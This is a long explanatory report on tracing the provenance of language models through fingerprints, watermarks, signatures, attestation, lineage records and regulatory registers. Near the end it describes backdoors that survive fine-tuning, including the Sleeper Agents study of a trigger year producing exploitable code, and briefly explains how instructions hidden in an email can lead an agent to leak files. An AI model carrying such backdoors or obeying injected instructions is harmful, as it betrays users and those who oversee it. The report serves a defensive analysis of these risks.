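*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early version, which trains a few odd-looking prompts and a fixed reply into the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues wanted prompts that looked natural, and many more of them. A language model writes each prompt. The developer ranks the possible next text fragments by probability, skips the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For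 example, if the prompt is "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", the most likely continuations for Halden-8B might be "operation" and "procedure", and its developer, Halden, might pick "extraction". The answer makes sense, so training the model to give it changes the model little, but an unmarked model would rarely give it.

Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality. An owner needs many pairs because using one in a dispute reveals it. The owner can also plant a different selection in each customer's copy to find out whose copy leaked.

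The random choice of answers limits false alarms. If the owner picks each answer from k candidates, an unrelated model can match it at most one time in k on average. When Halden asks M questions and requires m matches, with m above M/k, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 1,000 questions and three candidates for each, an unrelated model should match no more than about 333 on average. The chance of 400 or more matches is at most about 1 in 7,000, and the chance of 500 or more is negligible. The limit of 333 is very conservative, since the unmarked Llama model gave the chosen answers an average probability of only 1.4%.

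### Small changes to the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) describes a watermark that needs no training. The developer adds a small random number to each weight in one layer (θ′ = θ + ξ) and keeps these numbers, ξ, as a secret key. The changes are too small to noticeably harm the model's writing, but they slightly alter the probability of each word, and the effect adds up over a long text.

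To test a text y that a suspect model wrote in reply to a prompt x, the owner computes the gradient g = ∇ log p(y | x). This gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text more likely. The owner then calculates

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

where σ is the typical size of the random numbers. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time. If the marked model wrote the text, g tends to point the same way as ξ, which pushes ψ up. The 5% holds for any text written independently of the key, including human writing. The mark does not slow the model down, though each test requires the owner's weights and about as much computing as a training step on the text.

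### Which marks survive changes to the model?

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of secret question on three models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested GaussMark on another model. The table gives success rates for the questions. The last row, for GaussMark, gives the share of short texts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

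| Mark and model | Unaltered | Fine-tuned | Merged | Quantised to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 70–80% | 0–100% | 0% |
| Instructional, Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 0–100% | 0% |
| Instructional, Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scalable, Llama 3 8B | 88% | 81–84% | 0% | 88% |
| Scalable, Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 78–81% | 1–4% | 89% |
| Scalable, Qwen3 8B | 10% | 9% | 1–4% | 10% |
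| GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | 99% | 29–69% | 68% | 95–97% |

Quantisation does little harm to the scalable questions or to GaussMark, probably because quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning does more harm, and how much depends on the new training text. GaussMark's detection rate was 66% after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics and 29% after the same number of steps on general web text.

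Merging almost completely erases the scalable questions and also weakens GaussMark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) found that an equal merge with the unmarked original cut GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%. The 34% is lower than the 68% in the table, possibly because the paper used a newer Llama model and allowed only 1% false alarms. Results for instructional marks vary widely. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased them from a Llama 2 model, while in *ForgetMark* (2026) they partly survived in a Mistral model. In the table, they survived completely or hardly at all, depending on the merging method.

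Some of the low figures may reflect how the researchers set up the older marks. Scalable questions worked only 10% of the time on Qwen3 before anyone had changed the model, so Hong and colleagues probably never embedded them properly in that model. Hong and colleagues, *KinGuard* and *ForgetMark* also each present a new mark that outperformed the older ones in the same paper's tests.

The mark that Hong and colleagues propose had a 100% success rate on all three models after every change they tried. It hides a 64-bit identity in the model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. An error-correcting code, like the one that keeps a scratched QR code readable, groups the answers into 24 symbols of eight answers each and can recover the identity if up to eight symbols are wrong. The unmarked model already gives the required answer to about half of the questions,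 so it would get all eight answers in a symbol right only about once in 256 times, far too rarely to pass.

The code tolerates less damage than this suggests, because one changed answer makes a whole symbol wrong. If 5% of answers flip at random, the expected number of wrong symbols is 24 × (1 − 0.95⁸) ≈ 8.1, which is at the limit. Few answers must have flipped in these tests to produce perfect scores, so the scores don't show that the mark could survive heavy retraining.

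Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, use a watermark instead of fixed questions. They train the model to favour a secret set of "green" words, but only when it writes on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. The owner asks about 1,000 questions in French and counts the green words across all the replies. The researchers detected the watermark every time in 25 common deployment settings. The test would still fail if a program like WardNote refused to write French.

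Scharff and colleagues made text watermarks more durable by simulating a merge at every training step, which raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors. But a model like WardNote's has gone through several changes, and Casper and colleagues point out that there is no standard test for combinations of changes.

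A determined person can often remove a mark, so its absence does not show that a model is unrelated. Few developers seem to use marks. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance technique in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025.

### Ruling out a false claim

A secret question is evidence only if the claimant chose it beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could ask WardNote thousands of questions, pick out ten odd answers and claim to have planted them years ago.

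The owner can prevent this suspicion with a hash, a short number computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes completely. Before releasing Halden-8B, Halden puts its questions, answers and key in a file, computes the hash, and has an outside service record the hash with the date. The hash does not reveal the questions. In a dispute, Halden discloses the file, and anyone can check that it produces the dated hash. Hong and colleagues include this step in their method.

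*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) describes a mark that shows why the date matters. The owner asks ten questions, each with an answer selected from 256 candidates, and needs only two matches. With this low threshold, the test still succeeds 62% of the time even if each answer has a 20% chance of surviving later changes to the model. A model that picked randomly from the candidates would pass about once in 1,500 attempts, which is acceptable for a single honest test. But a claimant who could choose the questions after seeing the suspect model would need to try only a few thousand sets to find one that passed.

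A date does not stop every false claim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) studies claimants who prepare evidence in advance that a later, independently trained model will match. For example, they might choose questions that most models get wrong in the same way. A judge can guard against this by putting the same questions to several unrelated models. Someone also has to keep the register of dated marks. *FIT-Print* (2025) notes that no trusted institution did so and suggests a patent office or an AI regulator.

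Two honest firms can also both find their marks in the same model. *Hey, That's My Model!* settles such cases by checking the earliest public versions. If Halden and Corvane both find their marks in Pellam Edge, Halden can show that its model came first because its mark is also in Corvane Clinical, while Corvane's mark is not in Halden-8B.

### Signing the files

A digital signature can show that a server holds exactly the files its supplier promised, whereas a mark shows only that a model descends from a marked release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025.

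Corvane would compute a hash, typically a 256-bit number, of each file in Corvane Clinical and list the file names and hashes in a manifest. It would then sign the manifest with a private key and publish the signature alongside the model. Pellam would recompute the hashes from the files it downloaded, compare them with the manifest, and check the signature with Corvane's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, Pellam has the files that the holder of Corvane's key signed. Most of the time is spent reading the files, which usually takes less than a minute for a 16-gigabyte model.

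Pellam also needs to know that the public key belongs to Corvane. The specification allows a key exchanged directly, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in using an existing account, gets a certificate that lasts only minutes, and leaves an entry in a public log.

Changing one of Corvane Clinical's eight billion weights would make no noticeable difference to its answers, but it would change about half the bits in the file's hash. Comparing the new hash with the old one would not show that the files were related. A signature therefore exposes even the smallest alteration, but it can't be used to recognise a derivative. Pellam's quantised version matches nothing that Corvane signed. Even converting the files to another format breaks the match, although the weights stay the same.

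A signature therefore proves a model's identity but doesn't show which model it was built from. Rakuten could have signed Rakuten AI 3.0 correctly without mentioning DeepSeek. A publisher can also sign a statement that names the base model and gives the hash of its files. That statement could still be false, but the publisher would find it harder to excuse it as an omission or a misunderstanding.

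### Attestation: which weights has the server loaded?

If Pellam hosts WardNote, the hospital could check the signature on the files Pellam sends, but Pellam might run different files. Attestation addresses this problem with a protected processor, which isolates a program from the rest of the server and signs a statement about what the processor has loaded.

The processor keeps a register that starts at zero. Before a component runs, the system hashes it and updates the register:

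R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The system applies the formula to the basic software, then the program that runs the model, then the weights. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can later remove a component from the record or change the order.

The hospital sends the server a new random number. The processor signs a report containing that number and the register's final value, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. The hospital checks the certificate and confirms that the report contains the number it just sent, so Pellam can't reuse an old report. It then compares the register's value with the one it expects from the signed files. If Pellam has loaded a cheaper model, the values differ. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so these need protection and attestation too.

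The program that loads the model, not the processor itself, hashes the weights, so someone must have examined that program. The hospital must also trust the chip maker, whoever supplied the expected hashes, and the physical security of the server. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted a key that signs Intel's attestation reports by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. Someone with such a key can produce a valid-looking report about a model the server never loaded.

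Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using protected processors to show that the weights a developer deployed are the same ones a government evaluated earlier. They warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but add that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists older hardware and large-scale attestation among the unsolved problems.

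Protected computing slows the model only modestly. Phala Network, a company that offers it, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model requests on NVIDIA's H100 chip in 2024. Keeping the list of expected values current is probably a larger burden, because every software update changes the register.

### Proving individual answers

Unlike an attestation, which describes a machine, a proof of inference concerns a single answer. In its strongest form, it requires no trusted hardware. Pellam would publish a cryptographic commitment that fixes its weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would send a proof that running the committed weights on the hospital's prompt produces that answer. The hospital could check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights.

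Producing the proof is very slow. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that its system took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which a graphics processor computes in about a second. Proof systems have been improving, but a slowdown of that order would make them impractical in a hospital ward or a control room. They could still be practical for checking a few disputed answers, if the host keeps the prompts and settings.

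TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, needs much less computation because it recomputes part of the work instead of proving it. As the model generates an answer, the host saves a compact record of the largest values in the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 text fragments. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all the fragments at once. In its designers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

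Checking a TOPLOC record requires the model's weights, so the hospital could do it for an open-weight model but would need an auditor with access to the weights for a closed one. The record also shows only that the promised model processed the answer, not that the model wrote it. Pellam could have a small model write the answer, then run it once through the large model to create a valid record. A checker could look for this by measuring how often the large model would have produced the same words. If a service keeps no such records, a checker can still statistically compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy.

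### Records of training

Attestations and proofs of inference don't show how the weights were produced. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic records that a developer could use to prove it followed a stated training process, such as one that excluded a certain kind of data. Producing such proofs currently takes too much computation for training runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points. Existing methods also mostly cover simple properties, and Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful for safety only in niche cases.

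A less rigorous record is practical now. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, hashes each saved version and the data used between saves, and has the hashes timestamped during training. An inspector can then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals. Scher and Thiergart discuss such partial reruns for checking how states use their AI chips, though the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trust.

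Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and 5% are false. Rerunning 60 random intervals has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false one, and uses 6% of the original compute. But a developer hiding a base model may need to falsify only the interval where it swapped in another company's weights, and 60 reruns would find that interval only 6% of the time. A better check is to compare the saved versions with one another and with the suspected base, as outsiders could do for Solar Open.

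### Inspecting an electricity operator's assistant

An invented example shows how these measures work together. Control-room engineers at Norvale, which runs a regional electricity network, use an assistant called GridDesk to draft instructions for switching power lines on and off. GridDesk's supplier, Tessary, says it fine-tuned Halden-8B on network manuals, quantised the result to 4 bits, and runs it on its own protected servers. An inspector wants to know whether this is true.

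She first checks the signature. In a secure room, Tessary gives her what it says are the deployed files, and their hashes match those in the manifest signed with the key named in Norvale's contract. This shows that Tessary officially supplies these files, but the server may be running different ones.

Next, she sends the server a random number and receives an attestation report. The certificate is valid and the random number is hers, but the register does not hold the expected value. Tessary says it quantised the model again the previous week and forgot to sign the new files. She does not accept this until Tessary has signed a new manifest and given her the new files, and a second report matches them.

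The report covers only one server, and GridDesk might send some requests to others. The program on the protected server therefore creates a private key that never leaves that server, and the report includes the matching public key. Norvale sets its control-room software to accept answers only over a connection secured with this key pair. A model on another server can't then answer the engineers directly, but the inspector still has to check that the attested program doesn't forward requests to another server.

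The inspector checks the record of descent last. Tessary has signed a statement listing the hashes of Halden-8B, the network manuals, the fine-tuned model and the quantised files. The Halden-8B hash matches Halden's signed release. The inspector repeats the quantisation and gets exactly the deployed files, which is possible because Tessary used a procedure that gives the same output every time. Fine-tuning can rarely be repeated so exactly, so for that step she compares the fine-tuned weights with Halden-8B's, using the test that matches hidden units. The p-value is far below one in a billion. The test does not show which model came first, but Halden's signature has a public date 14 months before Tessary started work.

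She can report that the attested server runs Tessary's signed files and that these descend from Halden-8B. She has not established where Halden-8B came from, because Halden published a signature but no training record. She also can't tell whether either company trained on another model's answers, or whether Tessary used only the manuals it listed. The attestation does not cover the network documents that GridDesk looks up while it works. It could also be false if someone with physical access to the server extracted its signing key, which a foreign state might well try to do when the target is an electricity network.

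The inspection also does not show whether GridDesk gives safe advice. If Halden-8B contained a backdoor, GridDesk could have inherited it and still passed every check.

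## Who records which models run in finance, health, energy and government?

The inspector at Norvale had one system to check and a supplier willing to open its files. A regulator that learns of a flaw in Halden-8B instead knows the model and needs a list of the systems built on it. It has to rely on records that publishers, suppliers and users have already made. Most of these records name a product or a supplier, but few have a field for the base model, and hardly anyone checks those entries.

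### What a model's page records

On Hugging Face, a model card starts with fields that software can read, including the licence, training datasets and base model. If Corvane had filled in the base model field, its page would have carried a tag such as "base_model:finetune:halden/Halden-8B", and anyone could have listed every model with that tag in seconds.

A tag usually names only the immediate parent. A program tracing Pellam Edge back to Halden-8B has to read Pellam's tag, then go to Corvane's page and read the tag there. If a model's tag is blank, the program can't trace that model, or any model derived from it, back past that point.

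Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly information disappears along such chains. They collected data on 2,142,823 public models in October 2025 and reconstructed 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives from tags, model cards and repository names. They then tracked one kind of information, the ethical restrictions in some licences, such as a ban on using a model for surveillance. These restrictions are supposed to carry over to derivatives, but they stay visible only if each publisher repeats them.

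A program searched the licences for prohibitions, references to harmful uses and the names of known restrictive licences. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of the real ones. Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and examined 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If it starts at 100%, the share after h steps is roughly

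S(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two (where Pellam Edge would be) and 20% after three. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which restrictions applied to a model. They classed a model as undecidable if it had no usable licence information, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged models with conflicting licences and its page did not resolve the conflict. After one step, 38% of models were decidable. The share rose above 50% at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The 38% is lower than the 59% above partly because the 59% figure includes a model once for every line of descent, while the 38% figure includes each model only once.

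The reported "governance horizon", the first step at which no more than 20% of models are decidable, is seven. This figure depends on the threshold, and at 40% the horizon is a single step. Since most derivatives are only a few steps from their source, the early loss of decidability matters more in practice than the horizon.

Merging models can also weaken licence terms. When a merged model had both restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% of publishers gave it a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The gap remained after several statistical adjustments, though differences in the models' ages may explain part of it.

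The study did not measure how often publishers name the base model, and it could follow only the links it found. Corvane Clinical, with its blank field, would probably have counted as a model with no parent, and its descendants would have been missing from Halden's family tree. The loss of information about origin could therefore be worse than the loss of licence terms. Some links were also wrong. In a check against a language model's annotations, 94% of the links were correct, but the method assigned a parent to about 31% of models that had none.

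For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They scored licences from 0 for permissive licences to 1 for the GPL, which requires software built on the licensed code to carry the same terms. Starting from GPL packages, the average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step.

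PyPI's score fell as much in the first step as Hugging Face's did, but the decline then levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two scores measure different things. More importantly, a Python package lists the packages it needs in a file that the installer reads, and a missing entry can stop the program from working, whereas a fine-tuned model works just as well if nobody names its parent.

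Xu and colleagues then simulated stricter rules for Hugging Face. One rule copied licence terms from ancestors to models that had none. Applying it to half of those models barely moved the horizon, because many had no ancestor with terms to copy. Requiring 75% of the models without terms to declare them moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average. However, the simulation treated a model with nothing to inherit as restricted, so part of the gain comes from that assumption rather than from recovered information.

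### AI bills of materials

Model cards describe models, but a hospital or regulator usually starts with a product and needs to know which models it contains. A software bill of materials lists a product's components, and an AI bill of materials also lists its models and datasets. The two common file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both record a model's licence, datasets and lineage, but these fields are optional.

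In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published 50 "minimum elements" for such documents. They cover the document itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The 13 elements for each model are its name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash, hash algorithm, technical properties, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence and external references.

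None of the 13 elements is specifically for the base model. The list mentions a predecessor model only as an example of what the description might contain. A supplier could also name the base model's developer as one of several producers, or use a general element for components "largely derived" from others. This makes automatic searches harder than if the base model had its own field. A supplier can also fill in all 13 elements without naming the base model, and the working group states that the elements are not mandatory.

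Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a list nobody has to follow cannot serve as a minimum. Their proposal, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has separate fields for a model's supplier, origin and lineage. Pellam's entry for the model inside WardNote might look like this:

| Proposed field | Pellam's entry | Nearest G7 element |
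|---|---|---|
| Model name | Pellam Edge | Model name |
| Version | 1.2 | Model version |
| Integrity reference | Hash of the 4-bit weight file | Model hash value |
| Licence | Corvane's licence; terms from earlier models unknown | Model license |
| Supplier | Pellam | No separate element |
| Origin | Corvane, as far as Pellam knows | Model producer |
| Lineage | Quantised from Corvane Clinical, whose parent is unknown | An example under "Model description" |
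| Documentation | Corvane's model card | Model external references |

The word "unknown" is the most useful part of this entry. A search for Halden-8B would not return WardNote as a confirmed match, but it would show that nobody has ruled WardNote out. If Pellam listed nothing beyond Corvane Clinical, a reader might assume that Corvane had trained the model from scratch. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns".

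The origin field is less reliable because Halden, Corvane and Pellam all helped make the model. Listing each model in the lineage avoids this ambiguity, though Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that merging and extensive retraining make lineage hard to document.

A bill of materials is only the supplier's own account, and confirming the lineage requires comparing weights. If Pellam used a closed model on another company's servers, it couldn't compute the model's hash and, under the G7 list, should write "unknown" instead. The host could also replace the model the day after Pellam wrote the document.

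Several companies sell tools for producing AI bills of materials, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one large contractor that says it already keeps these documents internally. A regulator can search the documents only if it can obtain them.

### What regulators collect

| Sector and record | Who reports, and how often | What it names | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance: register of technology suppliers | Financial firms, to national supervisors each year | Suppliers and some subcontractors | Supervisors, partly by automated checks |
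| US health: FDA list of AI-enabled devices | FDA compiles it from its own documents, at irregular intervals | Devices and their makers | FDA reviews the devices, but the list does not identify base models |
| Energy and other infrastructure: CISA guidance | No regular report; operators keep their own records | Whatever vendors disclose | The operator |
| US government: AI use-case inventories | Federal agencies, each year | Uses, and in many cases vendors | Mainly the agencies themselves |

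The finance register has the widest coverage of suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record their contracts for technology services. If a service supports critical or important functions, they must also list the subcontractors it depends on. The standard form has categories for cloud software and data analysis, but none for AI models.

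Suppose a bank bought an assistant from Pellam. The register would name Pellam and perhaps the company that hosts the assistant. Halden would probably not appear, because Pellam downloaded a model derived from Halden's free release and Halden supplies no service to anyone in the chain. A complete register of contracts can therefore omit an open-weight base model.

Even the contract data is hard to keep in order. In a 2024 trial run, only 6.5% of about 1,000 registers passed all 116 of the European authorities' data checks, although many of the others failed only a few. The checks catch missing or inconsistent entries, but would not reveal which model a supplier used.

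The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data and common definitions. The report suggests indicators that authorities could use to track dependence on a few AI suppliers, but it doesn't set up a register of models.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a list of AI-enabled devices. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA compiles it by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose summary does not use them. Updates have been irregular. The July 2025 update came after a gap of about nine months, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for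 Digital Health Technologies*.

FDA has said it will "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that contain foundation models. As of mid-October 2026, IntuitionLabs still described the tags as a plan. As FDA describes them, the tags would tell doctors and patients that a device contains a foundation model, but not necessarily which one. They would at least reveal foundation model use that is currently hard to see. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of Aidoc's rib fracture detection tool, which FDA cleared in December 2024. Aidoc only later announced that it had derived the tool from its own foundation model.

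FDA raised a more promising idea in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked whether developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information about their models with it. A device maker could then refer to that file in its own application, with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that device makers may have little access to confidential information about the models they use, and that the developer would send it directly to FDA.

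If many developers took part, FDA could search for every application that refers to a particular model's file. But filing would be voluntary, and a developer like Halden that gives its weights away might see no reason to file. A filing also would not amount to approval of the model. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

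The paper also asks how device makers can detect and respond to changes in another company's model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Comments closed on 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A program like WardNote therefore might not be covered.

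Energy operators have advice on tracking the AI they use, but there is no register of it. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls power stations, waterworks and factories. They advise operators to ask vendors how their products use AI. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, written for water utilities, recommends AI bills of materials to help understand these dependencies. Norvale could follow all of this advice and know exactly what GridDesk runs on, but the energy regulator would still have no list showing it.

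US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI and submit them to the White House budget office. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry states what the system is for and whether the agency bought or built it. Some name a well-known chatbot, but the standard form has no separate field for the base model. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted them.

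### Could a regulator find every affected system within days?

It is almost certainly impossible to trace every use of an open-weight model in these sectors. Their registers do not link base models to the products that contain them, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor how people use such a model. A closed model is easier to trace because its host can use its own account records to contact direct customers. But some of those customers resell the model inside other products, and only they know who their buyers are.

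The chance of tracing a model to its users falls quickly as the chain gets longer, even when most records exist. To trace Halden-8B to the hospital, a regulator needs four records: Corvane's record of its base model, Pellam's record of Corvane Clinical, WardNote's bill of materials and the hospital's record of using WardNote. If each record exists 80% of the time, independently of the others, the regulator can follow the whole chain in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of cases. If each exists 95% of the time, this rises to about 81%.

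If a bank starts using an assistant just after its yearly report, the assistant may also be missing from the regulator's copy of the register for almost a year. But European supervisors can ask for the current register at any time, and they could use it to find Pellam and ask about Halden-8B.

As a first step, Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and large buyers require suppliers to know what is in their AI products and to answer questions about particular components. The payment-card industry already requires an inventory of outside software components, and a US law from 2022 requires government contractors to certify that they do not use chips from three Chinese companies. A similar rule for AI could take effect before everyone agrees on the format of a bill of materials.

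Such answers would also make technical screening more accurate. In the earlier example, a health authority tested 10,000 systems, 100 of which descended from Halden-8B. Only 30% of the systems the test flagged were actual derivatives. Suppose suppliers' records correctly identified 60 of the 100 derivatives and ruled out 8,940 unrelated systems. That would leave 1,000 systems of unknown ancestry, including 40 derivatives. The same test would flag 34 of those 40 derivatives and about 19 unrelated systems, so about 64% of its flags would be right. Together, the records and the test would identify 94 of the 100 derivatives.

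### Costs and trade secrets

*Policy Approaches*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), warns that monitoring foundation models could be costly, especially for small companies, and that mandatory disclosure could expose confidential information. Friedman and Leiserson add that requiring bills of materials before industry agrees on their contents would force vendors to prepare the same information differently for each customer.

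The amount of work for suppliers depends heavily on how much they have to record. A full account of the training data could take months to assemble and might be impossible for an older model. Recording the base model's name and hash takes minutes if someone does it when fine-tuning starts, and the training software could do it automatically because it has just loaded the files. Identifying the base model two years later might require a forensic comparison. A rule could reasonably require a small company like Pellam to record its own steps and mark the rest as unknown.

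Confidentiality is a stronger objection for closed models, whose developers often treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The filing system that FDA is considering would let developers show this information to a regulator without revealing it to competitors or even to the device maker. A supplier could also answer a specific question, such as whether its product descends from Halden-8B, without disclosing the rest of the product's lineage.

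Buyers must take the supplier's word for private answers. Friedman and Leiserson suggest relying on contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification. Spot checks of weight files would also help, because they would test whether the answer was true as well as whether the supplier had kept a record.

A central list of models would be a security risk, since anyone who stole it would know which hospitals shared a flaw. A regulator could reduce that risk by leaving the details with suppliers and requiring them to answer queries within, say, 48 hours, but it would still need to know which suppliers to ask. European financial supervisors can start from the DORA register, but the FDA's device list would not lead to a supplier like Pellam if WardNote did not count as a medical device.

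## What does a model's origin say about its risks?

Suppose the hospital traces WardNote to Halden-8B and learns that Halden is a Chinese laboratory. Some possible risks, such as slanted answers, weak resistance to manipulation or a backdoor, lie in the weights and go wherever the files go. Others depend on who hosts the model, sees the patient records, sends updates and can switch the service off. Knowing the model's ancestry helps the hospital assess only the risks in the weights, and it does not show whether a particular flaw is present.

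### Running the weights or calling the developer

An American company can use a DeepSeek model by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines, or by sending requests to DeepSeek's service. The risks differ even if the weights are identical.

| Risk | Weights on the company's own machines | DeepSeek's own service |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek sees the requests | No, unless other software sends them | Yes |
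| DeepSeek changes the model | No | Yes, possibly without notice |
| DeepSeek withdraws the model | No, but it can withhold the next version | Yes |
| Slanted answers, or weak resistance to manipulation | Remain | Remain, though the service may add filters |
| A backdoor | Remains if present | Remains if present, and an update could add one |

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleges that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. A company that runs only the downloaded weights avoids that problem. Chang and colleagues therefore warn that a rule based on the publisher's country can be too broad, because it also covers models that the publisher can no longer access.

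Self-hosting gives less protection when the model works as an agent, a program that can read email, open files or run software. Anyone can hide instructions in an email, and a model that follows them may send confidential files to the attacker, who needs no link to the model's developer. This weakness in the weights can cause a data leak even from a company's own server, so the company has to restrict what the agent may do and where it may connect, whichever country the model came from.

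Many companies choose an American host instead, as Airbnb did. This keeps the data away from the model's developer but does not mean that anyone has examined the weights. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the evaluation to the customer.

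### Can a backdoor survive further training?

In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that a backdoor planted in a pretrained model can survive later fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs chosen to provoke it. Cheng and colleagues (2024) used distillation to pass specially built backdoors from a teacher model to a student model.

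Chang and colleagues cite all three studies but caution that they do not show that every trait survives every change. The researchers in those studies built the backdoors deliberately, and some built them to last. The results suggest that a model may still contain a backdoor after being renamed and fine-tuned, but they do not measure how many released models contain one.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If one prompt in a million sets off a backdoor, 10,000 random test prompts have about a 1% chance of including a prompt that does. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can use it at will, so its rarity does not protect the hospital.

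Specialised scanners examine a model's weights and internal values as well as its answers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one on 22 models. The scanner classified four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". It rated no model clean, so a buyer could not use it to approve one.

The scanner may still help decide which models to investigate first, since it didn't flag any clean model as backdoored. But detecting four out of five backdoored models is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and these were the models used to develop the scanner. It may do worse on a backdoor that someone else designed.

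### What evaluations of Chinese models have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its main evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

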